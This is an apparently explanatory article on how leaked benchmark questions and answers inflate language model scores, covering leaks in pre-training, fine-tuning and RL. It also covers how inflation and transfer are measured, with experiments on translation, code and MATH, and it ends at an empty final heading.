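# How leaked test answers inflate language model benchmark scores, in pre-training and in fine-tuning

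## Static benchmarks, leaked labels and how inflation is measured

A static benchmark is a fixed, published set of test questions with reference answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models. The reference answer to a question is its label, which may be the letter of the right option, a number, a worked solution, a translation or a program. The method is older than language models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the method to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking the results on the test set.

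The split matters because the score is useful mainly as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Few people need a model to solve 1,319 particular arithmetic problems whose answers are public. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Benchmark accuracy is a fair guide to generalized accuracy only if the questions are new to the model. A model that has seen the answers may recite them, which raises its benchmark accuracy without improving its generalized accuracy.

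A leak, or contamination, is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, with or without their labels. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, use "contamination" more narrowly, for leaks that give some signal of the correct label, and treat exposure to the questions alone as separate and milder. Developers can also train for a benchmark without using its test items, for instance by writing thousands of similar exercises. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" to distinguish it from leaks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not consider such practice malpractice, but they show that it also distorts comparisons between models.

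Six benchmarks recur in the research on leaks:

- MATH: 5,000 competition mathematics problems, each with a worked solution that ends in a short final answer.
- GSM8K: 1,319 grade-school word problems, each with a few lines of working and a number.
- HumanEval: 164 Python functions to write from a description, each with a reference program and a set of tests.
- MBPP: short, basic Python tasks, again with reference programs and tests.
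- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. The label is a letter.
- GPQA: hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also with a letter as the label.

### One token or two hundred

The format of the label affects how much a model must remember to profit from a leak. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a multiple-choice benchmark an evaluator can arrange the prompt so that the very next token is the answer. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out, there is then no need to generate text at all: the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. A leak has to shift a single token. (Blind guessing already earns 25% when there are four options, so scores on such tests start well above zero.)

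In a generative task, the model must write out its answer. Suppose it has memorised a worked solution of 200 tokens and gives the correct next token 99% probability at every step. If it picks tokens according to those probabilities, its chance of reproducing the whole solution without an error is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per token, the chance is 82%. The errors in this example disappear at temperature zero, because temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

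That calculation overstates how hard recall is, because graders of mathematics usually check only the final answer, and graders of code run the tests and ignore how the program is written. A model that departs from the memorised text can still reach the correct answer through its own working, particularly if it was already fairly good at mathematics.

### How test answers get into each stage of training

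Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The model reads very large text collections and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A "mid-training" phase followed, with 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and then a shorter phase on long documents. Researchers who cannot afford training at this scale often take a finished base model and train it further on next-token prediction. They call this continued pre-training and use it as a cheap substitute for full pre-training.

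*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that test answers get into pre-training mostly because developers want nearly all the text there is. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two ways benchmarks end up in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many training sets. Either the benchmark was built from web text that was already there, or someone uploaded the finished benchmark afterwards, for example to a GitHub repository. A scraper that picks up an uploaded benchmark file gets the questions and labels together. The effect is less clear when the training data contains only the web text a benchmark was built from. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of French-English models, suggests that many pages of the how-to site WikiHow may be in web-crawled training sets. It leaves open whether larger models do well on questions drawn from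 WikiHow for this reason or because they are better models.

The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which pooled evidence from many researchers, lists 317 cases of test sets appearing at least partly in a training corpus or a model. The corpora it lists come mainly from Common Crawl, GitHub or a mixture of sources. Test items also enter training data more directly, through ready-made question collections. Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training data and found complete validation or test splits. Much of this contamination was inside existing datasets such as Flan, whose makers had put benchmark items into text templates.

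Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pre-training and uses far less data. The model trains on prompts paired with the responses that the developer wants. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the response counts towards the loss. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the SFT set for one version of Olmo 3 has 2 million examples, or about 3 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for the main pre-training mix.

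Developers assemble SFT sets from public question collections, logs of chatbot conversations, and synthetic exercises that a stronger model writes, sometimes starting from benchmark problems. All of these can contain test items. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier post-training project from the same institute, checked public datasets against its own list of benchmarks. It counted a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also occurred in a single training prompt. By that measure, the coding set Evol CodeAlpaca overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, and two collections that include mathematics, NuminaMath-TIR and Daring-Anteater, overlapped with 18.2% and 30.7% of MATH respectively. A million logged chatbot conversations overlapped with 17.7% of HumanEval and 10.3% of MMLU, presumably because people paste test questions into chatbots. The check looked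 only at prompts, so it does not show that the training data included the right answers. It also caught problems that differed from a test item only in their numbers, and filters of this kind miss reworded questions.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress how much this differs from pre-training and SFT, which raise the probability of a given text. In RL, the reward may be just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so only the grader uses the label, and the model never receives it as text to imitate. Training on a leaked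 question instead makes the model's own correct attempts more likely.

RL needs questions with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist of such questions. *Tulu 3* ran RL on prompts that resembled GSM8K and MATH test questions but were not the same ones. The same practice would leak test answers if the training prompts were poorly separated from the test set.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 models and found that the developers of only 9 reported how much their training and test data overlapped.

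### Clean twins, inflation and transfer

Finding a test set in the training data does not show how much it affected the score. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their mid-training data, ran that phase with and without the leaked material, and got a higher GSM8K score without it. They attribute this to a difference in format between the leaked copies and the test, an explanation they take from the developers of another open model. In the same comparison, scores on several other benchmarks were substantially lower without the leaks.

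For this comparison, researchers need to train a second model in the same way as the contaminated one but without the leaked items. They can also vary the amount of leaked material in the contaminated model's training data, measured as a number of copies or as a share of training tokens.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures inflation under unusually strict controls. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four candidate values, and made the correct choice depend on a private fact that nobody could infer from the task. Singh then fine-tuned one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half. Each copy served as the other's control, so every task had a score with exposure and a score without. Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage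 points, depending on the model and the programming language, which is modest given that the training data repeated each fact dozens of times.

Inflation is the contaminated model's score on the leaked benchmark minus its clean twin's. In Singh's experiment, all of it is recall, because there was no skill to learn. But real test questions can also serve as practice, so a model trained on a few thousand worked mathematics problems may get better at mathematics. Palavalli and colleagues saw this effect when they trained the small model GPT-2 Large further on test data for summarising and question answering. Training on other examples from the same datasets, which were not in the test, often raised the score just as much.

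A second measurement, transfer, is therefore necessary. Like inflation, it is the contaminated model's score minus its clean twin's, but on a comparable benchmark that did not leak. Over-estimation is inflation minus transfer, the part of the gain that does not carry over to unseen tasks.

In an invented example, a clean model scores 60% on benchmark A and 40% on benchmark B, which covers similar material. An otherwise identical model that was also trained on A's answers scores 72% on A and 43% on B. The 12-point gain on A is inflation, the 3-point gain on B is transfer, and the 9-point difference between them is over-estimation. If the contaminated model had scored 52% on B, over-estimation would be zero. The leak would still break the rules, but the model would have improved about as much as its score on A suggests.

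The idea of judging a leak by what fails to carry over owes a good deal to Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, who define contamination itself as inflated performance that does not generalize. A lot then hangs on the choice of benchmark B. They consider reworded versions of the original questions, fresh questions of the same type, and a different benchmark for the same skill. A model that has memorised the content of a question but not its exact wording will pass on the reworded set and fail on the fresh one. (Singh uses the word transfer for gains on reworded versions of leaked tasks. Under the definitions above, those gains belong with inflation.)

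Benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so subtracting a model's score on one from its score on another does not reliably measure inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues work with released models that have no clean twin, so they use a set of reference models to predict a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on a reference benchmark. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark should score 37% on the original but scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. A clean twin avoids most of this problem because each subtraction stays within one benchmark. But three points gained from 40% may not represent the same improvement as three points gained from 60%, so over-estimation is a rough quantity even in a clean experiment.

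### What a small test cannot show

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. The difference between two independent scores with equal errors has an error √2, or about 1.4, times as large. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 of those errors on either side of zero. At 50% accuracy this gives, in percentage points:

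| Benchmark | Questions | Error of one score | Error of a difference | 95% range for chance differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of the AIME mathematics competition | 30 | 9.1 | 12.9 | ±25 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 5.5 | ±11 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |

The row for 30 problems understates the uncertainty, because the formula becomes unreliable below a few hundred questions (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). Even with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often small enough to be noise (*evalci*, 2026).

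Over-estimation is noisier because it combines four scores. In the invented example, if both benchmarks had 164 questions and the scores were independent, the 9-point over-estimation would have a standard error of about 7.5 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,319 questions in each benchmark, the standard error would be about 2.7 points and the effect would be clear.

One advantage of twin models is that researchers can compare them question by question, since both answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller shows that this reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and have equal standard errors, the difference has the same standard error as a single score.

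None of these formulas accounts for random variation between training runs. *Tulu 3* fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, and its average score across the benchmark suite was 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages from five seeds were within 0.3 points of one another. A contaminated model and its clean counterpart come from separate training runs, so where researchers have trained only one of each, the seed alone could account for a measured inflation of 2 points.

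## Translation test sets in pre-training, with and without the answers

A machine translation test item consists of a source sentence and a reference translation, which is the label. Both are ordinary text, so a web crawl can pick up one without the other. This makes translation convenient for measuring how much a leaked label adds to the effect of a leaked source sentence. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured this in pre-training in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

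Both models trained on the same 325 billion tokens, of which 60% were English text, 35% were text in other languages, and 5% were sentences paired with their translations. The test items came from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. Before adding any test items to the training data, the researchers discarded those for which more than 70% of the tokens in either the source sentence or its translation were already there. This removed about 10% of the items, mostly because only the source or only the translation matched. Items that matched on both tended to be simple sentences such as "I give this book 10 stars!"

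They then leaked the remaining items in one of three forms: the source alone, the translation alone, or both together in the format of the test prompt (the word "German", the German sentence, the word "English", the English sentence). They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies, either 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training or in small amounts spread between the 30% and 90% marks.

Each contaminated run started from a checkpoint of the clean run and was then compared with it. Their shared early training removes much of the random variation between them. But the experiment used only one initialisation and one data order, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single language.

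### How BLEU rewards recall

Translation researchers often score output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in the reference. The scorer works out what share of the output's words appear in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then applies a penalty, B, if the output is shorter than the reference:

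BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

One of the German test sentences has the reference "Diego Cocca will become the new national team trainer for Mexico". Suppose a model writes "Diego Cocca becomes the new national team coach of Mexico", a good translation. It matches 7 of 10 words, 4 of 9 pairs, 2 of 8 triples and 1 of 7 four-word runs, for a geometric mean of 0.325. The output is one word short, which makes B about 0.90, so the score is 29. A model that recites the reference scores 100. Real scorers pool the counts over the whole test set, but the same effect applies. Memorizing references can therefore raise a model's BLEU score a lot even if it already translates well.

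### One copy of the pair against a hundred copies of a half

Averaging the scores that Kocyigit and colleagues list for 13 translation directions gives the following inflation, in BLEU points, for leaks at the 90% mark:

| Model | Copies | Source only | Translation only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B | 10 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| 1B | 100 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +5.2 |
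| 8B | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| 8B | 10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 8B | 100 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

In both models, a single copy of the source sentences paired with their translations raised scores more than a hundred copies of either half did. The source sentences alone had essentially no effect. The translations alone may have helped slightly when there were many copies.

Across all leak timings, the largest inflation in any one translation direction was about 30 points for the 8B model and about 9 for the 1B model. On average, leaking source texts with their translations inflated the 8B model's scores 2.5 times as much as the 1B model's.

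To see how much of this was real improvement, the researchers measured transfer on the 2024 WMT test sets. For English to German, the 8B model's results with late paired leaks were:

| Copies | Inflation (WMT 2023) | Transfer (WMT 2024) | Over-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 2.1 | 14.5 |

The model learned a little about translation from the leak, nearly all of it from the first ten copies. The next ninety copies added about 7 points on the leaked test and 0.3 on the new one. Across all conditions, over-estimation reached 26 points, but it was negligible when only one half of each translation pair was leaked.

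A one-point gain in BLEU doesn't represent the same improvement at every level of quality, and BLEU favors verbatim recall, so the researchers also used MetricX, a neural network trained to judge translation quality, on which lower scores are better. The ordering was the same. With 100 copies added late in pre-training, the 8B model's English-to-German score improved from 3.64 to 2.21 when the source and translation were leaked as pairs, but only to 3.51 when the source alone was leaked and 3.53 when the translation alone was leaked.

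### Timing and language

A leak concentrated at one point in training immediately raised scores by as much as 60 BLEU points, but the gain shrank as training continued. On German to English, with 100 copies of the test pairs inserted 30% of the way through training, the 8B model jumped to about 70 BLEU and finished near 40, while the clean model finished at 33.6. Early leaks gave the highest peaks, perhaps because the learning rate (the size of each training update) is larger then, but late leaks gave larger gains at the end of training.

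Spreading the copies through the training data produced no sharp peak and tended to leave the most inflation, even more than the late leak. This is probably the most realistic condition, since developers usually shuffle their pre-training data. Experiments with late leaks therefore exaggerate the problem compared with a single early exposure, but not compared with scattered copies.

The leak raised scores only when the model already had some knowledge of the language. The researchers planted test items in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had deliberately left out of the training mix. Even with 100 copies of each pair, the 8B model scored below 2 BLEU in all three, about the same as without the leak. But the amount of text required seems to be small. Hebrew web text made up less than half a percent of the training tokens, and 100 copies of each pair added late in training still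 raised the Hebrew to English score from 38.6 to 59.9 BLEU.

Above that threshold, the leak did not raise scores more when the model was better at a language. The 8B model averaged 19.0 BLEU translating out of English and 26.4 translating into it, yet 100 late copies added 14.9 points out of English and 13.9 into it. A plausible explanation is that the model must know a language well enough to store and reproduce a sentence in it, and that beyond this point a weaker translator has more to gain from copying.

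### Why the halves do so little apart

Next-token training explains most of the pattern. A model trained on a German sentence followed by its English translation learns to give those English words a high probability after that German sentence. When the test presents the same German sentence in the same format, the model outputs the translation it memorised.

Training on the German sentence alone makes the model better at predicting German text, which it doesn't have to write in the test. Training on the English sentence alone makes the model more familiar with that sentence but doesn't teach it to connect the sentence with the German prompt. Once the model has translated the first few words normally, that familiarity might help it complete the sentence, which would explain the small gains from training on many copies of the translations.

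Kocyigit and colleagues tested this account with two further variants, planting both halves of each item as separate, unlabelled texts, either in the same training batch (the group of examples behind one update) or in different batches. Both variants inflated scores more than the translation alone but less than the prompted pair, and the same-batch variant had a larger effect than the different-batch one. The extra effect was larger in the 8B model. So the link between the halves does not have to be written down in full. A model that can already translate may be able to supply part of it, although the experiment used only one copy, late in training, and does not show how.

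Leaked translations can also inflate scores in translation directions that a model did not train on. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this in Bloomz, an open multilingual model whose training included the translation benchmark FLORES, using a Llama model as the uncontaminated control. FLORES has the same sentences in some 200 languages, and Tan and colleagues attribute the inflated scores in these directions to memorised target-language text.

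This fits the account above, because Bloomz had presumably learned those sentences as answers to translation prompts from other source languages, whereas the translations that Kocyigit and colleagues planted on their own had no prompt attached. So when a test set has many parallel languages, a leaked answer can inflate scores even if it leaked with an equivalent question rather than the exact one.

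### Earlier evidence from small models

The comparison between questions and labels is slightly older than the translation work. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, pre-trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. One version saw no planted test data, another saw the text of the test items, and a third saw the text followed by the evaluation prompt and the answer. Each result is an average over three training runs:

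| Test | Clean | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (word overlap, F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 16.44 | 17.91 | 19.49 |
| SST-2, positive or negative sentiment (accuracy) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |

On the two tasks where the model writes its answer, leaking the text alone raised scores somewhat, and adding the label raised them by a larger amount. In the translation experiment, leaking the source sentences alone did not help. Part of the reason for the difference may be that in these two tasks the text and the answer are in the same language and share many words. In SQuAD the answer is a phrase from the passage, so a "text only" leak already contains it, though it isn't marked as the answer.

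SST-2 looks like a counterexample, because the model trained on the text alone scored higher than the one trained on the text with its labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added prompts acted as noise. I would not conclude much from this result either way, because 55.8% of the items are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. The MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

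They also tried up to 20 copies. On several tests, the score rose at first, then began to fall at around 10 copies. In the translation experiment, some language pairs showed the same pattern, but the average score kept rising. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) later extended the range to 3,162 copies on MATH.

### Code, where pairing sometimes made no difference

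Split leaks can easily occur in programming tasks, because a function and its unit test, or two versions of a program in different languages, often sit in separate files. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of leak: the input alone, the output alone, both in separate places, and both joined. The tasks were translating between programming languages, writing code from a description, and describing existing code.

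They first pre-trained two small models from scratch, a 150-million-parameter GPT-2 and the similar-sized RoBERTa, and then fine-tuned them on up to 100,000 clean examples of each task, for 50 passes over the data. After that, no form of leak made a significant difference, including the joined pairs. In translation from Java to C#, GPT-2 scored 30.94 with the paired leak and 30.88 without it. (The measure was CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores the most common code fragments.)

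But the small models had learned the pairs. When the researchers tested GPT-2 directly after pre-training, the same leak raised its Java-to-C# score from 21.0 to 34.8. When they fine-tuned it on only 500 examples, the advantage generally lasted through the first five passes and then faded. So the amount of clean fine-tuning on the same task apparently made pairing irrelevant.

The larger models in the study, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion, were not fine-tuned in this way. Retraining them was impractical, so Yang and colleagues searched the models' published training data for code that had leaked in each form and collected 100 examples per task. For comparison, they renamed the variables and functions in the same examples so that the models would not have seen those exact versions.

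Joined pairs gave both models a significant advantage. In describing Java functions, for instance, StarCoder's ROUGE-L score (another measure of word overlap) was 47.9 on the original items and 40.4 on the renamed ones. Inputs alone, outputs alone and separated pairs gave no significant advantage.

This comparison is less controlled than one with an otherwise identical model trained without the leaked data. Renaming might make code harder to handle whether or not it had leaked, but examples with only one side leaked went through the same renaming without a consistent drop in scores, which counts against that explanation. The result for separated pairs is weaker evidence, because the researchers could test it only on translation between programming languages, and the large models' training data had no joined pairs for that task to compare it with.

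Yang and colleagues conclude that developers who clean pre-training data need not spend effort on test items that leaked only in part or in separate pieces. That seems too lenient as a general rule, given the gains from separated halves in natural-language translation and the Bloomz result. Still, a count of leaked questions is a poor measure of how much a score has risen, because an overlap percentage like those from *Tulu 3* could accompany a large inflation or almost none.

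### Items seen and still answered wrongly

Even a model that has memorized a test item may fail to answer it. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) took 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly, continued its pre-training on 300 of them for ten passes, and held out the other 300. They did this with four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short text.

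The main aim was to compare ways of detecting leaks. One detector prompted the model to write out the answer options. The model closely reproduced at least one option for at least 98% of the planted MMLU questions. Another detector gave the model the options but only the last seven words of the question, and checked whether it chose the correct answer. On this test the models got between 41% and 71% of the planted MMLU questions right. The detector's reported error rates imply that they also got 21% to 37% of the unplanted questions right. Exposure therefore raised accuracy by roughly 20 to 35 percentage points, but the models still got many of the planted questions wrong.

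The shortened question makes this test harder than the benchmark, so the figures are not estimates of ordinary MMLU accuracy after a leak. But Hidayat and colleagues report that models also miss leaked items more generally. They suggest this is because continued pre-training teaches the model to predict the text of the item, whereas the evaluation compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. A model can therefore learn the wording of all four options without learning which letter to prefer.

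## The MATH test set copied into pre-training

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues pre-trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to measure how much the leak raised their scores. Math graders check only the final answer, whereas BLEU gives a translation partial credit for every phrase it shares with the reference. A small model that recites nine tenths of a leaked math solution and then goes wrong will therefore usually score zero.

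The models use the architecture of Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, but they started from random weights, so Alibaba's training data could not affect the result. They come in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. Each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The web text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages filtered for educational value. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of test-set copies, so every contaminated model has a clean model of the same size to compare it with.

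The design gives the leak a good chance of raising scores. Every copy contains a problem and its solution in the template that the evaluation software uses for its prompts, the form of leak that inflated scores most in the translation experiment. The copies are shuffled throughout training, so the model keeps seeing them until the end.

One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, or 280 for each problem with its solution. Copies replaced web text, which kept the total number of training tokens constant. But larger models trained for longer, so the same number of copies made up very different shares of their data:

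| Model | Training tokens | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 3,162 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34M | 0.68 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 21% | – | – |
| 153M | 3.1 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 46% | – |
| 344M | 6.9 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 64% |

A dash means that the copies would take up more tokens than the entire training run. The top dose fits only in the largest model's training run, where almost two thirds of the tokens came from copies of the MATH test set. No developer would do this by accident. The extreme doses are useful for finding the shape of the curve, but not for estimating how much a typical leak inflates scores.

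The scores also depend on a repair to the scoring software. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Evaluation Harness, a popular testing tool from the research group EleutherAI, and found that it removed the box marking the final answer in a MATH solution before passing the answer to a checker that needed the box to find it. Only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions counted as correct, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%. EleutherAI accepted a fix and included it in version 0.4.8 in August 2025. MATH scores that other researchers obtained with the same checker before then may be too low.

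### Little at 10 copies, a jump at about 100

With up to 10 copies of the test set, scores stayed near those of the clean models. At about 100 copies, scores jumped, and at temperature zero many of the heavily contaminated models scored close to 100%. Larger models generally did better, although the copies made up a smaller share of their training data.

The loss fell steadily as the number of copies rose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, at low temperatures, this steady fall came with a sharp, non-linear rise in score. At temperature zero, a leaked solution can become much more probable without changing the score, as long as a wrong token still ranks first at some step. Once the right token ranks first at every step, the model outputs the whole solution.

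*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a case where one wrong token stopped a model from reciting a training text. The model was supposed to continue the text for 50 tokens. It ranked the correct token first for the first 36, but second for the 37th. At temperature zero, it therefore chose a different token, and its output never returned to the original. Yet the original continuation was more probable as a whole than the one the model produced.

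A model with 344 million parameters and almost no ability in mathematics cannot recover from such a slip by working out the rest of the problem, as a stronger model might, so its score depends on recalling the whole solution without error. This probably makes the jump steeper than it would be in a stronger model, which might need to recall only the one or two steps it could not work out.

The number of copies, or their share of the data, predicts the effect of a leak only if the size of the model is also known. *The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper that Schaeffer also led, proposes that memorisation depends on capacity (the number of parameters) and incentive. Incentive is how much the model can reduce its training loss by memorising the test set, relative to everything else it could learn. If the test set is 2% of the training tokens, memorising it lowers the overall loss noticeably.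 If it is a millionth, memorising it barely lowers the loss, and the rest of the data competes for the same parameters.

Much larger models show the same dependence on share. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in pairs, one with inserted texts and one without. They inserted each item a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They inserted the same texts into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and on nearly all tasks the 8B model needed more copies in the longer run to reach the same level of memorisation. At equal numbers of copies, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model.

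The threshold of about 100 copies is therefore specific to this experiment, and leaks that make up far less than 2% of the training tokens can still raise scores. The models that Wei and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens did better on items from three benchmarks after training on them just once. In the MATH experiment, each problem appeared about once every 69 million tokens in the 344M model's training data at 100 copies, more than a thousand times as often. A general threshold of 2% would wrongly imply that ordinary leaks are harmless, because a run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's, would need some 84,000 copies of the MATH test set to reach it.

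Model size must account for some of this gap, and the format of the label probably accounts for much of the rest. Two of the three benchmarks are HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge), where the model only has to give the correct option a lower loss than the alternatives. The third, PopQA, requires a written answer, but only a short fact such as a name. On all three, a small increase in the probability of the right answer can be enough to get a question right. A single copy also raised scores in the translation experiment, where the labels were whole sentences, but BLEU gives credit for partial recall. MATH has long labels and all-or-nothing grading, which makes it one of the benchmarks more resistant to a small leak.

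### Reworded problems and changed numbers

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the contaminated models on two altered sets of the leaked problems, one with changed wording and one with changed numbers. Scores fell to the baseline on both.

A problem with new numbers needs a new calculation, so this set is the closer of the two to a test of transfer. By that measure, transfer was about zero, and over-estimation was about as large as the whole inflation. The reworded problems keep their original answers, so a model that had stored the connection between a problem and its answer could still have scored well on them. These models had apparently stored the exact wording of each problem and the text that followed it, and could not find the answer when the wording changed.

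This is good evidence about how such small models use a leak, but weak evidence about whether models can learn from leaked mathematics. The clean models solve almost no MATH problems, so to show transfer, a contaminated model would have had to learn algebra and arithmetic almost from scratch, from 5,000 examples repeated many times. A more capable model already has most of the necessary skills, and a few thousand worked solutions might well improve how it applies them. The 8B model in the translation experiment, which could already translate, did improve slightly on new test sentences.

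Wei and colleagues provide a fairer test on some tasks, because their clean models are larger and better at those tasks. They compared the contaminated and clean models on items from the same benchmarks that they had not inserted into the training data. In most cases the contaminated models did no better. They did slightly better on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, and worse in other HellaSwag settings.

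The leak harmed performance on WinoGrande. Each item is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, and many sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or so, which reverses the correct choice. After training on one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on sentences they had not seen in any form. Presumably they matched it to the sentence from training and gave that sentence's answer. They also failed to transfer what they had learned between formats. When items had leaked as multiple-choice questions and the researchers tested them as gap-filling, accuracy could fall further as the number of copies rose.

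Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of leaked examples is too little to learn a task from. That would explain why their models showed no transfer, but it doesn't imply that transfer never happens. Their benchmarks also have short labels, which contain no reasoning to learn, whereas a MATH solution demonstrates a method. Finding out how much a competent model learns from leaked worked solutions requires experiments on a competent model.

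### One copy and the loss floor

The most striking claim in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* is about a single copy. It rests on a scaling law, which is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of several models in order to predict the loss of larger ones. A standard form is

L(C) = E + K × C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computation spent on training and E, K and a are constants estimated from the data. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. The loss approaches E, which researchers call the irreducible error: the loss that would supposedly remain after training with unlimited computation.

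The estimated floor on MATH test loss, meaning the lowest loss that unlimited computation could reach, was 3.594 for models trained without copies of the test set and 0.0347 for models trained with 316 copies. If these are average losses per token with natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 2.7% and 97% for the correct next token. Models trained with one copy reached a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that including one copy of the test set lowers the loss further than unlimited computation on clean data could.

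This compares a measured loss with an extrapolated one. The largest model has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about ten times as many tokens, so the curve covers roughly a hundredfold range of computation and is then extended to infinity. A small error in the curve's estimated shape could move the floor substantially. The floor also depends on the particular web pages used for training. Large models that train on plenty of mathematics almost certainly assign competition solutions a probability higher than 2.7% per token, whether or not they have seen these ones. So 3.594 is better read as the loss this training recipe seems to be approaching than as a limit on what a model can achieve without leaked solutions.

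Lower loss on the test set may also come from learning the style of the solutions rather than memorising them. One copy of the test set contains 5,000 examples of MATH's typesetting commands, stock phrases and boxed final answers, which may be rare in educational web pages. Learning these conventions from the leak could help a model predict every MATH solution a bit better. Adding one copy of MATH's separate training problems to another model's pre-training data would show how much of the improvement comes from familiarity with the style.

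The distinction may also help explain a disagreement that Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that verbatim memorisation after a single exposure is an "illusion". A model can get better at predicting a text after one exposure and still be far from able to recite it.

With one copy of the test set in the pre-training data, accuracy on MATH barely differs from the clean baseline, as expected at such high losses. If the copy reduced the loss from 3.6 to 3.0, a large improvement by the standards of scaling laws, the typical probability of the correct token would nearly double, from 2.7% to 5%. But the chance of producing even ten correct tokens in a row would still be about one in ten trillion. The leak is therefore visible in the loss long before it affects the benchmark score.

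### How recall decays along a solution

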